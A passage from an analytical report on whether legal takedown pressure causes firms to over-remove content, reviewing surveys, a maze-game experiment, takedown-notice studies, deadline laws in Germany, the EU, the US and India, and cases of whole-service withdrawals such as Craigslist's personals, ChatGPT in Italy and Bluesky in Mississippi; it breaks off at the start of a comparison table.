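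In a survey for *Privacy and Legal Automation*, Penney (2019) asked 1,296 Americans to imagine that they or a friend had received a DMCA notice saying that something they had posted had been removed. Only 34 per cent said they would challenge a removal they believed was wrong, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's summary. Women were less willing to do so, as were people with strong privacy concerns, which makes sense because a counter-notice reveals the user's identity. Penney also found that telling people about their legal rights can reduce the deterrent effect of notices.

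People may not do what they predict in a survey. A 2020 report from the French Ministry of Culture, also summarised by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, covered real experiences and found much more resistance. Of the French users whose uploads had been blocked, 58 per cent had challenged the most recent decision, and 56 per cent of those challenges succeeded. Users with blocked uploads made up only about 4 per cent of the country's internet users, so the result comes from a small part of the sample.

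Both figures are far above the counter-notice rates in platforms' own reports, partly because those rates include justified removals, while Penney asked only about removals that people thought were wrong. The French success rate is a stronger reason to doubt that silence means a removal was correct, because more than half of the users who objected got their material back.

Users of a withdrawn AI model will probably complain, but Anthropic could not have restored access in response until the government lifted its June order. A platform, by contrast, can put a video back when it receives a valid counter-notice.

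### A takedown game with mazes

In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, Fiala and Husovec (2022) tested what happens when objecting to a takedown becomes worthwhile. They recruited 148 social science students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands to play a game in pairs. One player represented a provider and the other a content creator, but the instructions called them A and B and never mentioned takedowns.

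In each round, the provider had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. Half of the mazes did. Answering "yes" meant taking the content down, and "no" meant keeping it up. The creator saw the same maze for 30 seconds, because creators usually know their own content better than a platform does.

Both players started each round with 10 tokens, worth two euros. A "yes", right or wrong, cost the creator 4 tokens and the provider nothing. A "no" cost the creator nothing, but each wrong "no" in a set of five rounds added ten percentage points to the provider's risk of losing everything earned in that set. A provider who had no idea which answer was right therefore added an average of five points to the risk of losing about 50 tokens by saying "no", an expected cost of 2.5 tokens. This reproduces the one-sided penalty in the incentive model.

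The creator could pay 2 tokens to object, but the computer passed on only one objection in four to the provider, who could then reconsider. Even if the provider accepted every objection received, a creator who objected to a takedown would end the round with 5 tokens on average, compared with 6 for not objecting.

All the students played 15 rounds under these rules. For the next 15 rounds, 72 of them continued as before, while the other 76 could also use an outside dispute body. A creator whose objection had failed could pay this body 5 tokens to review the case. If the provider's answer was wrong, the body reversed it and made the provider pay the creator 8 tokens. If the answer was right, the creator lost the fee. Fiala and Husovec note that the fee could also be presented as a deposit, since a creator who wins gets it back.

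A creator who successfully fought a wrongful takedown now finished with 11 tokens, and one who fought and lost finished with minus 1. For the provider, blindly answering "yes" now carried an expected loss of up to 4 tokens if the creator knew the right answer, compared with 2.5 for blindly answering "no".

| Last 15 rounds | No dispute body | Dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful takedowns, as a share of providers' first decisions | 30% | 19% |
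| Content wrongly kept up, as a share of first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Takedowns that creators objected to | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Without the dispute body, providers got 28 per cent of the mazes wrong in the first 15 rounds and 42 per cent in the last 15, and a growing share of their mistakes were wrongful takedowns. Creators objected to 20 per cent of takedowns at first and 12 per cent later. In the game, objection rates were low partly because creators had learned that objecting did no good.

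Most of the improvement from 58 to 75 per cent came from the dispute body's own rulings. When the dispute body was available, providers made fewer wrongful takedowns but left up more content that should have been removed, and the small drop in their total errors could have been due to chance. Their first decisions became more accurate only on the easier mazes, rising from 61 to 74 per cent correct. Creators used the dispute body 90 of the 97 times they could and won 58 of those cases.

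The result is also somewhat optimistic, because Fiala and Husovec programmed the dispute body never to make a mistake. The size of the gain also depends on the comparison. The students who got the dispute body had already reached 70 per cent correct outcomes in their first 15 rounds without it, and their rise to 75 per cent with it could be chance. Fiala and Husovec reply that errors normally increase with experience, so the early rounds are too high a baseline.

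The experiment is the best evidence here that one-sided penalties cause over-removal. Both groups had the same time limit and the same risk from leaving content up, but the group that also faced a penalty for wrongful takedowns made fewer of them. Because the time limit did not vary, the experiment cannot show how much a short deadline matters.

The game provides only weak evidence about the effect of vagueness. Its harder mazes are the closest equivalent to an unclear law, and they did not make providers more cautious. With the dispute body available, providers answered "yes" to 48 per cent of the easy mazes and 49 per cent of the hard ones. But the two kinds may not have differed enough for a proper test, since many of the "easy" mazes were hard to solve in 15 seconds.

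In the game, over-removal hurt the provider only if a creator fought back. In the field tests, a provider risked at most one small customer. These experiments therefore probably overstate how readily an AI company, which has sales to lose, would withdraw its main product under the same threat. Fiala and Husovec give Google as an example of a firm with more to lose from over-removal. European law sometimes requires Google to remove links to outdated or inaccurate information about a person, and the company disputes many of these requests, including in court. They suggest that it does so because gaps in the results make its search engine worse. However, Google can dispute one link at a time while the rest of its service keeps running, and Anthropic did not have that option on the evening of 12 June.

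## Takedown records and laws with short deadlines

Planted complaints show how a firm treats a false request, but not how many of the requests it receives are false. Researchers have estimated this using Lumen, an archive to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the takedown notices they receive.

### Errors in real notices

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) took a random sample from the 108 million removal requests the archive received between May and October 2013. Nearly all had gone to Google's web search, and software had apparently generated every request in the sample. The researchers and a team of law students examined 1,826 requests by hand, comparing the work the sender claimed with the page the sender wanted Google to drop.

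In 4.2 per cent of the requests, the work named did not match the page the request pointed to. One named the film *An Officer and a Gentleman* but pointed to *Anchorman*. Including less obvious problems, 28.4 per cent of requests raised a question about their validity. The most common problem, in 15.4 per cent, was doubt about whether the request met the DMCA's formal requirements, mainly because it might not have identified the work or the material clearly enough. In 7.3 per cent, the use might have been fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission.

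These shares may be too low. In about a quarter of cases the page was already gone, and the reviewers assumed such requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google had also withheld some refused requests from the archive.

In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, a much higher share, 70.2 per cent, raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of the requests, and none of that person's complaints was properly about copyright. Without that sender, the share falls to 36.8 per cent.

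Ten years earlier, before most large rights holders used software to send notices, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter read all 876 notices that reached the archive between January 2002 and August 2005. They found serious questions about the copyright claim in 31 per cent. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, more than half of the notices arose from disputes between competitors, which suggests one reason people might send weak claims. The senders and their targets changed almost completely between the 2006 and 2016 studies, so the similar shares do not show that accuracy stayed the same. Erickson and Kretschmer, who reviewed takedown studies up to 2021, think accuracy has improved since Google introduced structured forms for complaints.

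A study of Israeli domains found much better results for copyright owners. In *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement*, Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018) examined 9,890 requests to Google about pages on these domains, from the same six months of 2013. Two thirds of the requests did not concern copyright. Most of those came from a single abusive sender and complained about damage to someone's reputation. Of the copyright requests, at least 88 per cent identified clear infringement, 5 per cent probably targeted lawful material, and the rest were uncertain.

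Clearly valid copyright requests therefore made up only about 30 per cent of the whole Israeli sample, even though people with a real copyright claim were usually right. Most of their requests concerned pirated software, which is easier to judge than a parody or a quotation. As with image search, the overall result depends heavily on whether the count includes one prolific sender.

### From a faulty notice to a wrongful removal

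A faulty notice does not always lead to a wrongful removal. The copy of *Anchorman* may well have been pirated too, and Paramount owned both films, so removing the link may have harmed nobody with a right to complain. One enforcement company asked Google more than 57,000 times to remove links to file-sharing sites that had already closed. Those requests were useless, but they did not remove any lawful pages. A firm that receives a bad request may also refuse it. Conversely, a notice can meet every formal requirement and still target a lawful parody.

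Estimating wrongful removals requires knowing which requests Google granted and whether the pages were lawful. Madigan and Hartline (2016) criticise the 2016 study in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*. They argue that Google's 97.5 per cent compliance rate undercuts the complaint that many notices gave Google too little information to find the material. But Google would also reach such a high rate if it granted most requests without checking them.

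If the same rate applied to the sample, Google refused only 2.5 per cent of requests. Even if every refused request was mismatched, Google would still have granted about 1.8 million mismatched requests in six months, or 1.7 per cent of the total. The sample is small enough that the true minimum could be close to zero, and many of the pages were probably unlawful anyway. The 28.4 per cent figure is even less suitable as a rate of wrongful removal, because Urban and colleagues describe these requests as ones that would benefit from human review, not as certainly invalid.

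Erickson and Kretschmer followed the content instead of the notices, tracking 1,839 music parodies uploaded to YouTube in 2012. Four years later, 40.8 per cent had disappeared, and copyright complaints accounted for about a third of the removals. Many of the parodies should have qualified for an exception to copyright, although a parody can still infringe. Their review does not give the number of wrongful removals.

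Urban and colleagues confidentially surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. Most of the services said they removed content when they were unsure about a claim, and four granted every request. One service with a careful review board described rejecting a notice as "betting the company".

Some of the requests they described resembled orders with unclear scope. Senders often gave a title, an artist or a whole page of search results instead of the exact address of the material. Under the DMCA, a notice that does not identify the material's location is not enough to establish that a service knew about the infringement. Most services still tried to work out what the sender meant, and they removed lawful material on the same page if that was safer. Fearing statutory damages, staff at one service would search up to six times for material they could not find.

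This supports the claim that vague demands lead firms to restrict too much, at least when the possible damages are high. It also shows that firms try hard to find the right target before they give up and remove more. However, the firms were describing their own behaviour, and they benefit if lawmakers believe that liability makes them remove lawful content.

### Refusals and unlawful material that stays up

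Many firms refuse bad requests. Search companies told Urban and colleagues that they generally reject demands to remove a site's home page, whereas the Indian search engine in Dara's test had dropped three entire sites. At one large service, up to fifteen people might examine a difficult request. Services that received few notices and had loyal users were more willing to challenge requests. Some asked senders to withdraw doubtful claims, though one of them still removed the content if the sender insisted.

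Google also rejects some requests from senders it has reason to trust. Its trusted programme admits copyright owners and agents with a record of accurate notices, but the legal scholar Daniel Seng found that Google granted fewer than 86 per cent of requests from three members of the programme. Daphne Keller, who used to work at Google, writes in her survey for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that the company made a real effort to find bad requests while she was there. She expects small companies that have no budget for lawyers to be more likely to remove content without question.

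Larger firms do not always decide more carefully, however. The interviews suggest that most small services still have people review the notices they receive, while the largest ones process most notices automatically because there are too many to read. A large firm may therefore review a difficult notice very carefully and still comply with thousands of bad ones that nobody reads.

Unlawful material often stays online after a successful takedown request. In 85 per cent of the cases that Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren examined, Google had removed the link but the infringing material was still on the original page. Copyright owners also told Urban and colleagues that foreign piracy sites ignored their notices. Researchers cannot use the archive to measure how often firms wrongly refuse valid requests, because many refused requests never reach it.

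The researchers' interests also matter. Google and the Sloan Foundation helped pay for the 2016 study, though Urban and colleagues say neither funder directed the work or reviewed the results before publication. Madigan and Hartline, who wrote for an academic centre devoted to protecting intellectual property, dismissed the study as really a policy paper presented as independent research. They are right that almost all of its data concern one search engine, a limitation Urban and colleagues had stated themselves.

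The results do not simply follow the researchers' sympathies. In a later version of the work, Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017) reported that more than two thirds of the web-search requests targeted file-sharing sites, which supports the copyright owners' claim to be pursuing large-scale piracy. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, who produced the figure most favourable to copyright owners, criticise the takedown system and want more oversight of it.

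### Four laws with a clock

The DMCA asks only for "expeditious" removal. Four newer laws give platforms a fixed number of hours.

| Law | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), fully applied from 2018 | A complaint | 24 hours for plainly unlawful posts | €50 million for a company |
| EU regulation on terrorist content, applied from 2022 | An order from a national authority | 1 hour | 4 per cent of worldwide turnover |
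| US Take It Down Act, platform duties from 2026 | A valid request about an intimate image shared without consent | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation |
| India's amended IT rules, 2026 | An order from a court or government | 3 hours | Loss of protection from liability for users' posts |

In Germany and the United States, the platform has to assess a complaint itself, so it can make a mistake if it rushes. Under the EU and Indian laws, an authority has already decided what should be removed. A platform over-complies with such an order if it removes more than the order names, for instance by closing the whole account. Removing exactly what the order names is not over-compliance, even if the authority was wrong about the law.

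### What happened under NetzDG

Germany's NetzDG required large social networks to remove plainly unlawful posts, such as clear cases of criminal incitement or insult, within 24 hours of a complaint, and generally gave them seven days for less obvious cases. The maximum fine was €5 million, or €50 million for a company. The fines targeted failures in a platform's complaints system, not every wrong decision. The EU's Digital Services Act, which sets no fixed number of hours for removal, largely replaced NetzDG in 2024.

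In the first half of 2018, Facebook received complaints about 1,704 posts and removed 362 of them, or 21 per cent. Critics had expected platforms to delete almost everything users complained about. William Echikson and Olivia Knodt of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, concluded that year that the law had not made platforms delete posts without checking them first, and pointed to similarly modest removal rates at other large platforms.

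Facebook's count of NetzDG complaints was incomplete because many people used its ordinary reporting tools instead of the separate NetzDG form. In 2019 the German authorities fined the company €2 million for underreporting complaints. Still, Facebook rejected about four in five of the complaints it counted, so it was not removing everything to be safe.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, reached a much more critical conclusion in 2024. It collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, checked which later disappeared, and assessed whether those had been legal. In Germany, 99.7 per cent of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9 per cent of the deleted YouTube comments had been legal.

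The two results can both be true because they use different denominators. Suppose users complain about 1,000 comments, and a platform deletes 200, of which 190 were legal. The platform has refused 80 per cent of the complaints, but 95 per cent of the comments it deleted were legal. Echikson and Knodt count only how often a platform refused complaints, so their method cannot show whether the deleted posts were unlawful.

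The Future of Free Speech's method has a different weakness, which is that deletions need not involve fear of a German fine. A comment can disappear because its author or the owner of the page deleted it, or because it broke the platform's own rules against spam or abuse. In Sweden, which had no equivalent of NetzDG, 94.6 per cent of deleted comments were legal on both platforms, so the German figure would probably have been high even without the law. The gap of about five percentage points between the two countries could be due to NetzDG, or to differences in what they prohibit or in how people comment.

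NetzDG therefore offers little evidence that formal complaints led to mass over-removal. It is harder to say whether platforms tightened their own rules because of the law. If they did, they would have deleted more lawful posts without counting them as NetzDG removals.

### One hour in the EU, three in India

The EU gives a platform one hour to remove terrorist content after receiving an order from a national authority. The largest fines apply only to systematic or persistent failure to comply. An authority sending a platform its first order must normally explain the procedure and deadline at least twelve hours beforehand. If an order contains obvious errors or too little information to act on, the platform can ask for clarification, and the hour starts only once it gets an answer.

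That last provision removes much of the pressure to guess, because a firm that receives an unclear order under this regulation can ask a question without using up its time. Anthropic had 90 minutes and no comparable right to pause the deadline. The provision does not help with an order that is clear but too broad.

According to the European Commission, national authorities had issued at least 349 removal orders under the regulation by the end of 2023, and platforms had acted quickly on the great majority. These figures show how often and how quickly platforms complied, but not whether the material was terrorist content or whether platforms also removed lawful posts.

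Policy Circle's *IT Rules Amendment* reports that in February 2026 India cut its deadline for removing content from 36 hours to three, and set a two-hour limit for intimate images shared without consent. The three-hour limit applies to content that the authorities ask platforms to remove, according to *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026). When Dara tested the old 36-hour rule in 2011, a private complaint could trigger the deadline. India's Supreme Court limited the duty to court and government orders in 2015, so his results are a poor guide to the new limit.

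A platform that disobeys an order can lose its protection from liability for what users post, and Newsreel Asia (2026) predicts that this risk will lead platforms to remove lawful speech quickly. Akash Karmakar, an Indian technology lawyer quoted in Aaj News' *India tightens grip on social media with new three-hour takedown rule*, called compliance within three hours "practically impossible" and said the rule left no real ability to resist. His objection is strongest for legal review, since deleting a post takes only minutes. A platform that wants to challenge an order may have to remove the post first. These are critics' predictions, not measurements of what platforms have done since February.

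### Forty-eight hours in the United States

The Take It Down Act covers intimate images and videos shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, and the removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that platforms must remove the material and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a request. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so ignoring ten requests could cost a platform more than $500,000.

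The person requesting removal must state a good-faith belief that the image was shared without consent, but does not have to swear to it under penalty of perjury. The Act has no counter-notice procedure, and it protects platforms from claims over good-faith removals even if the image turns out to have been lawful. These rules make removal the safer choice for a platform in doubt. But leaving up a real intimate image causes severe harm that grows with every hour, so it may be reasonable to accept some mistaken removals.

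The official complaint system will mostly reveal failures to remove images, rather than over-removal. The FTC (2026) opened a website for reports about platforms that fail to remove images or have no process for requesting removal. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still encouraging people to report missed deadlines. The system has no obvious place for people to report that a lawful photograph was removed, so a lack of such complaints would not show that over-removal was rare.

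The early enforcement record includes clear signs of under-compliance. The FTC warned twelve companies whose tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. A firm whose business depends on the prohibited material has much more to lose by complying than a social network does by deleting one picture.

The FTC's chairman also asked platforms to consider using digital fingerprints to stop removed images from reappearing, and sharing those fingerprints with other organisations, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. This spares victims from filing the same request repeatedly. It could also spread a mistake, because a platform that receives the fingerprint of a lawful image may block the image without reviewing a complaint about it.

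### The deadline or the penalty

A short deadline can make careful review harder. Suppose a reviewer can check ten complaints an hour and five normally arrive each hour, but one evening 60 arrive at once. With a 48-hour deadline, the reviewer can clear the backlog in about twelve hours, even as new complaints keep coming. With a three-hour deadline, the reviewer can check only 30 of the 60 in time, and with a one-hour deadline only ten. The firm must then delete the rest unread, miss the deadline, or pay for more staff.

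In this example, cutting the limit from 48 hours to 24 changes nothing, but cutting it from 24 hours to one leaves most of the complaints unchecked. The effect also depends on what the firm needs to find out. Hiring more reviewers lets a firm read more posts in an hour, but it can't make a user answer a question about consent overnight. If a firm deletes everything unread because it has no reason to avoid mistakes, giving it a month to decide would not change that.

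These laws and records do not show that a shorter deadline increases wrongful removal independently of the penalty. The four laws differ in their fines, the material they cover and who decides whether it is unlawful, so comparing their removal rates would not isolate the deadline's effect. NetzDG introduced its deadline and fines together. Facebook's many refusals show that a 24-hour limit and a very large maximum fine do not always lead to blanket removal, perhaps because the fines targeted systematic failures, so a single wrong refusal carried little risk.

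There is better evidence for the effect of penalties. Fiala and Husovec kept the time limit the same in their game and found fewer wrongful takedowns when providers also had to pay for them. None of the studies above changed the time limit while keeping the penalty the same.

India's new rule comes closest to doing so, because platforms already risked losing their legal protection under the 36-hour limit. Researchers could compare orders from before and after 20 February 2026, when the change took effect, and count how often platforms removed posts that an order did not name. The same amendments also introduced labelling requirements for AI-generated material and wider duties to detect unlawful content, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, so the comparison would need to account for those changes. Researchers would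 also need to see the orders to know what each one required the platform to remove.

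## Cases where firms withdrew a whole service

Although a firm loses far more by closing a product than by deleting a post, some firms have closed products under legal pressure. Craigslist closed its personal ads in 2018, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada the same year, and the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi in 2025. Each firm was responding to a new law or order, but these differed in how clear they were, how much time they allowed and what penalties they carried.

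### Craigslist's personal ads

On 21 March 2018 the US Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The act made it a crime to run an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The basic offence carries up to 10 years in prison (Fortune, 2018). The maximum rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that their conduct contributed to sex trafficking.

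Two days after the vote, Craigslist closed every section of its personal ads, "even the platonic ones", as Gizmodo noted. The company said in a public statement that users can misuse any service and that it could not take the risk without endangering the rest of its site.

No deadline forced Craigslist to withdraw the service when it did. The president did not sign the law until 11 April, and the crime it created covered only conduct from that date on. Craigslist could have spent 19 more days working out a narrower response without risking prosecution for the new offence.

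The law's wording gave Craigslist some reason to worry. "Facilitate" is a broad word, and a prosecutor might have argued that a company that had known about disguised prostitution ads for years intended the result. On a plain reading, though, Craigslist was safe, because a site that simply fails to catch such an ad does not intend to promote prostitution. A federal court in Texas ruled that the law was not unconstitutionally vague in January 2021, almost three years after Craigslist had made its decision.

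Craigslist had tried a narrower closure in 2010, when it shut only its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers of sex moved to a rival site, Backpage. In 2018 Craigslist could have closed the sections most used for commercial sex and kept the ones for friendship. But sellers could have moved to whichever section stayed open, where they would have been hard to spot because their ads often offer "time and company" or a massage.

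How far Craigslist over-complied also depends on what was in the ads. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) says that ads for commercial sex had dominated the personals. If so, Craigslist removed many of the ads Congress was targeting, along with a smaller number from people looking for a date or a friend.

Prosecutors then made little use of the law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors brought at least 11 criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who ran commercial sex platforms. The prosecutors relied largely on racketeering and money-laundering statutes. By March 2021 they had brought one case under the 25-year provision, against the owner of a site called CityXGuide. In an earlier case under the basic offence, the judge acquitted the defendant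 on that charge. Officials told the GAO that the law was new and that the older statutes worked well. Craigslist may therefore have overestimated its risk, but the small number of cases does not prove this, because mainstream sites that might have made good test cases had already left the market.

The closure's effect is hard to determine because federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April, between Craigslist's decision and the signing of FOSTA. The GAO concluded that nobody could trace the later changes to the seizure or to FOSTA alone. Together, the seizure and FOSTA pushed many platforms overseas and split the market among many sites, which made investigations harder. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, whereas a request through a foreign government can take months or years. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to identify and locate victims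 and traffickers fell significantly after the seizure.

Zeng and her co-authors studied the Craigslist and Backpage shutdowns together and found no causal effect on any outcome they measured. Most advertisers and customers had quickly moved to other sites. The law professor Eric Goldman (2022), summarising the results in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, wrote that the volume of ads fell and then recovered, mainly on offshore sites that could still reach American customers. A separate group of economists concluded that the legislation did make it harder to sell minors online. The two findings are compatible, since the total number of ads can recover while ads selling minors stay rarer.

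*Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) describes a study, designed and run by sex workers, in which those affected said they were more exposed to violence and had lost tools they used to keep themselves safe. This is direct evidence of what they experienced, but the study had no comparison group and most of the complaints concern Backpage. All this research is about commercial sex, so it leaves out the clearest victims of over-compliance here, the people who used the personals for other reasons.

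### ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced an order, effective immediately, that barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training its models on personal data, did not tell people it was doing so, and did not check users' ages. Disobeying could have brought a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

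OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy that day and kept it running elsewhere. It could hardly have chosen a narrower block, because answering a question from anyone in Italy means processing that person's data. This arguably fell short of the order, since OpenAI's models had learned from web pages about Italians and users in other countries could still ask ChatGPT about an Italian politician. The block also covered only ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

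In April the authority published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after OpenAI withdrew it. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic contained no such list.

Because the block was sudden and covered one country, economists could use it to measure what people lose when an AI service disappears. They compared the change in Italian software developers' output with the change among developers elsewhere in Europe over the same days. If output in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the block.

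Estimates of how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected productivity differ a lot. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used hourly data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced Italian developers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italy with France and Portugal and estimated that productivity fell by 8.7 per cent just after the ban.

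The halving is the least reliable of these numbers as a guide to lasting harm, because it covers only two days and some of those developers were probably looking for a way around the block instead of writing code. The 8.7 per cent estimate is more plausible, but the mixed result for beginners means even the direction of the effect may differ between groups. All three count only code posted on GitHub, so they do not measure how the ban affected people such as students or translators. Copilot was also still available, so a ban on every AI coding tool might have done more damage.

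Many Italians seem to have looked for a way around the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* used data from other countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the ban. Actual searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, were well above the estimate. The paper also found that the number of people using the public entry points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, hardly rose. But use of Tor's "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, went up significantly on the first working day after the ban and stayed high.

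Searches for VPNs fell back to their earlier level once ChatGPT returned, according to *Beyond Code*. The data cover searches by all Italian internet users, so they do not show how many programmers used a VPN or whether the people who searched for one installed it.

Because of these workarounds, the 8.7 per cent understates the effect of losing ChatGPT altogether. If, for example, a quarter of the developers who had been using ChatGPT kept access through a VPN and lost no output, the others' output fell by about 11.6 per cent (8.7 divided by 0.75). The higher figure is a better measure of how useful ChatGPT is to programmers. But the lower one better reflects the harm a withdrawal does to developers as a whole, since some users will find a way back in during any real withdrawal.

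### News in Canada

Vagueness explains little of Meta's decision to remove news in Canada. The Online News Act requires the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news organisations whose work they make available, and a link counts as making it available. If the two sides cannot agree, arbitrators choose one side's final offer. Penalties run up to C$10 million for a first violation and C$15 million for later ones. The Act became law on 22 June 2023. Meta started removing news for everyone in Canada on 1 August, 20 weeks before the Act took effect on 19 December.

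Meta's duty was fairly clear, but the amount it would owe was not. The government estimated in September that Facebook would owe about C$62 million a year, a month after Meta had begun to pull out. A company that dislikes open-ended costs might leave for that reason alone. Calfee and Craswell's theory doesn't explain such a decision, because their railway fears punishment for breaking a standard, while Meta was worried about the cost of meeting one.

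Strictly, Meta did not over-comply. Canada's Online News Act requires platforms that carry news to bargain with news outlets, but it does not require them to carry news, so Meta could lawfully avoid the duty by removing it. Meta removed foreign news as well as Canadian news. Keeping foreign links might have brought the duty back, because the Act's definition of a news outlet is not limited to Canadian ones. The alternative was to pay, as Google did. Google had also threatened to remove news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year and kept its links.

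Meta had earlier blocked news in Australia, in February 2021, over a similar law, and lifted the block after about a week when the government agreed to amend the bill. The block appears to have worked as a bargaining tactic. In Canada the government did not give Meta what it wanted, and the block was still in place two years later, by which time a bluff would normally have ended. Meta may have preferred having no news to paying for it, since by its own account news made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. It may also have been willing to lose something in Canada to discourage other countries from copying the law. Either motive would lead to a long block, so its length is not evidence for one over the other.

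The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, found that a year into the block, Canadian news outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement (likes, comments, shares and similar responses) on Facebook and Instagram, and 43 per cent across social media as a whole. These figures don't measure readership, and some people may have gone straight to the publishers' websites. Early traffic figures showed little change in how much Canadians used Facebook. Meta's decision therefore did publishers a great deal of harm and Meta very little, as one would expect from Wu's account of intermediaries.

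### Bluesky in Mississippi

The Mississippi Legislature's *Walker Montgomery Protecting Children Online Act* (2024) takes its name from a 16-year-old who killed himself after blackmailers targeted him on Instagram. It requires social platforms to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to verify the age of anyone creating an account, and to get a parent's consent before a known minor can hold one. Platforms must also have a strategy for keeping material about self-harm, bullying, grooming and other dangers away from minors. The Act requires only that age checks give a level of certainty "appropriate to the risks" of how the platform handles information, and does not name a method that would suffice. Bloomberg Government's *Bluesky’s Mississippi Exit Highlights Cost of Age Verification* reported that companies could not tell which technologies would protect them from enforcement.

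The law was due to take effect in July 2024, but a federal judge blocked it. An appeals court let the state enforce it from 17 July 2025, SCOTUSblog reported, and on 14 August the Supreme Court refused to step in. Kavanaugh (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Lynn Fitch, Attorney General of Mississippi*, agreed with that refusal but thought the law was probably unconstitutional. Platforms therefore had very little notice that the law applied, though they had known for more than a year that it might.

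Bluesky blocked all internet addresses in Mississippi on 22 August. *Our Response to Mississippi’s Age Assurance Law* (2025) explains that the company had a small team, would have to check every user and keep track of which ones were children, and faced fines of up to $10,000 per user. Bluesky also objected to the law on privacy and free speech grounds. It contrasted Mississippi with Britain, where it checks ages only for certain content and features and does not record who is under 18.

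Bluesky's block in Mississippi rests partly on a broad reading of the law. The Act speaks of verifying "the person creating an account", which could mean new users only. Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, seems to have read it more narrowly, and from 15 August it stopped people under 18 in Mississippi from opening accounts. Bluesky could have done something similar. It was already running age checks in Britain, and on 10 September it announced checks for South Dakota and Wyoming while keeping Mississippi blocked, according to EFF (2025), a digital rights group that opposes the law. So Bluesky had at least part of a working age-check system and didn't use it in Mississippi. That counts against the idea that it couldn't tell adults from children, and fits its stated objection to the law's extra duties.

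Bluesky restored access for adults in Mississippi on 8 December, after 108 days, although the law had not changed. Users could prove their age with a payment card, a photograph of an identity document or the last four digits of their social security number. Mississippi Today's *Bluesky social media app restores access for adult Mississippians* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it now had "the technical means to offer a choice for older users" but would not build the parental consent and tracking systems. To avoid needing those systems, it kept out everyone under 18, including teenagers whose parents would have consented. That is still more than the law requires, but it is much closer to targeted compliance than the August block.

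Some users in Mississippi could still reach Bluesky during the block. The Mississippi Free Press interviewed six users there, four of whom had used a VPN. Another found that the app worked on her phone's mobile data but not on Wi-Fi. Six people are too few to estimate how common this was, and reporters looking for Bluesky users will mostly find those determined to keep using it.

The largest platforms, Meta, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and X, had still not introduced the required checks by December, the Mississippi Free Press reported, and none would tell the newspaper whether it was working on them. The attorney general's office did not answer questions about enforcement. Representative Fabian Nelson, a co-author of the bill, had said that these companies would have no trouble complying. They appear to have stayed open without complying, the opposite of what the over-compliance claim predicts.

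Size may explain the difference. If an age check costs $500,000 to set up, a service with 10,000 users in the state pays $50 per user, while one with a million pays 50 cents. A small firm is also less able to survive a mistake. Dreamwidth, a blogging site that also blocked Mississippi, wrote that one $10,000 fine would be "rough" but that fines for each user were "an existential threat". Dreamwidth had taken part in the lawsuit against the state and feared retaliation, so it may have expected enforcement where Meta did not. And a service that charges its users nothing, as Bluesky does, loses little income when it leaves a state with less than 1 per cent of the country's people. In the model for a single user, m is then close to zero, so even a remote chance of a fine is enough to make the firm leave.

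### Where the withdrawals stopped

| Withdrawal | Clarity of the duty | Time to act | Maximum penalty | Ability to separate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
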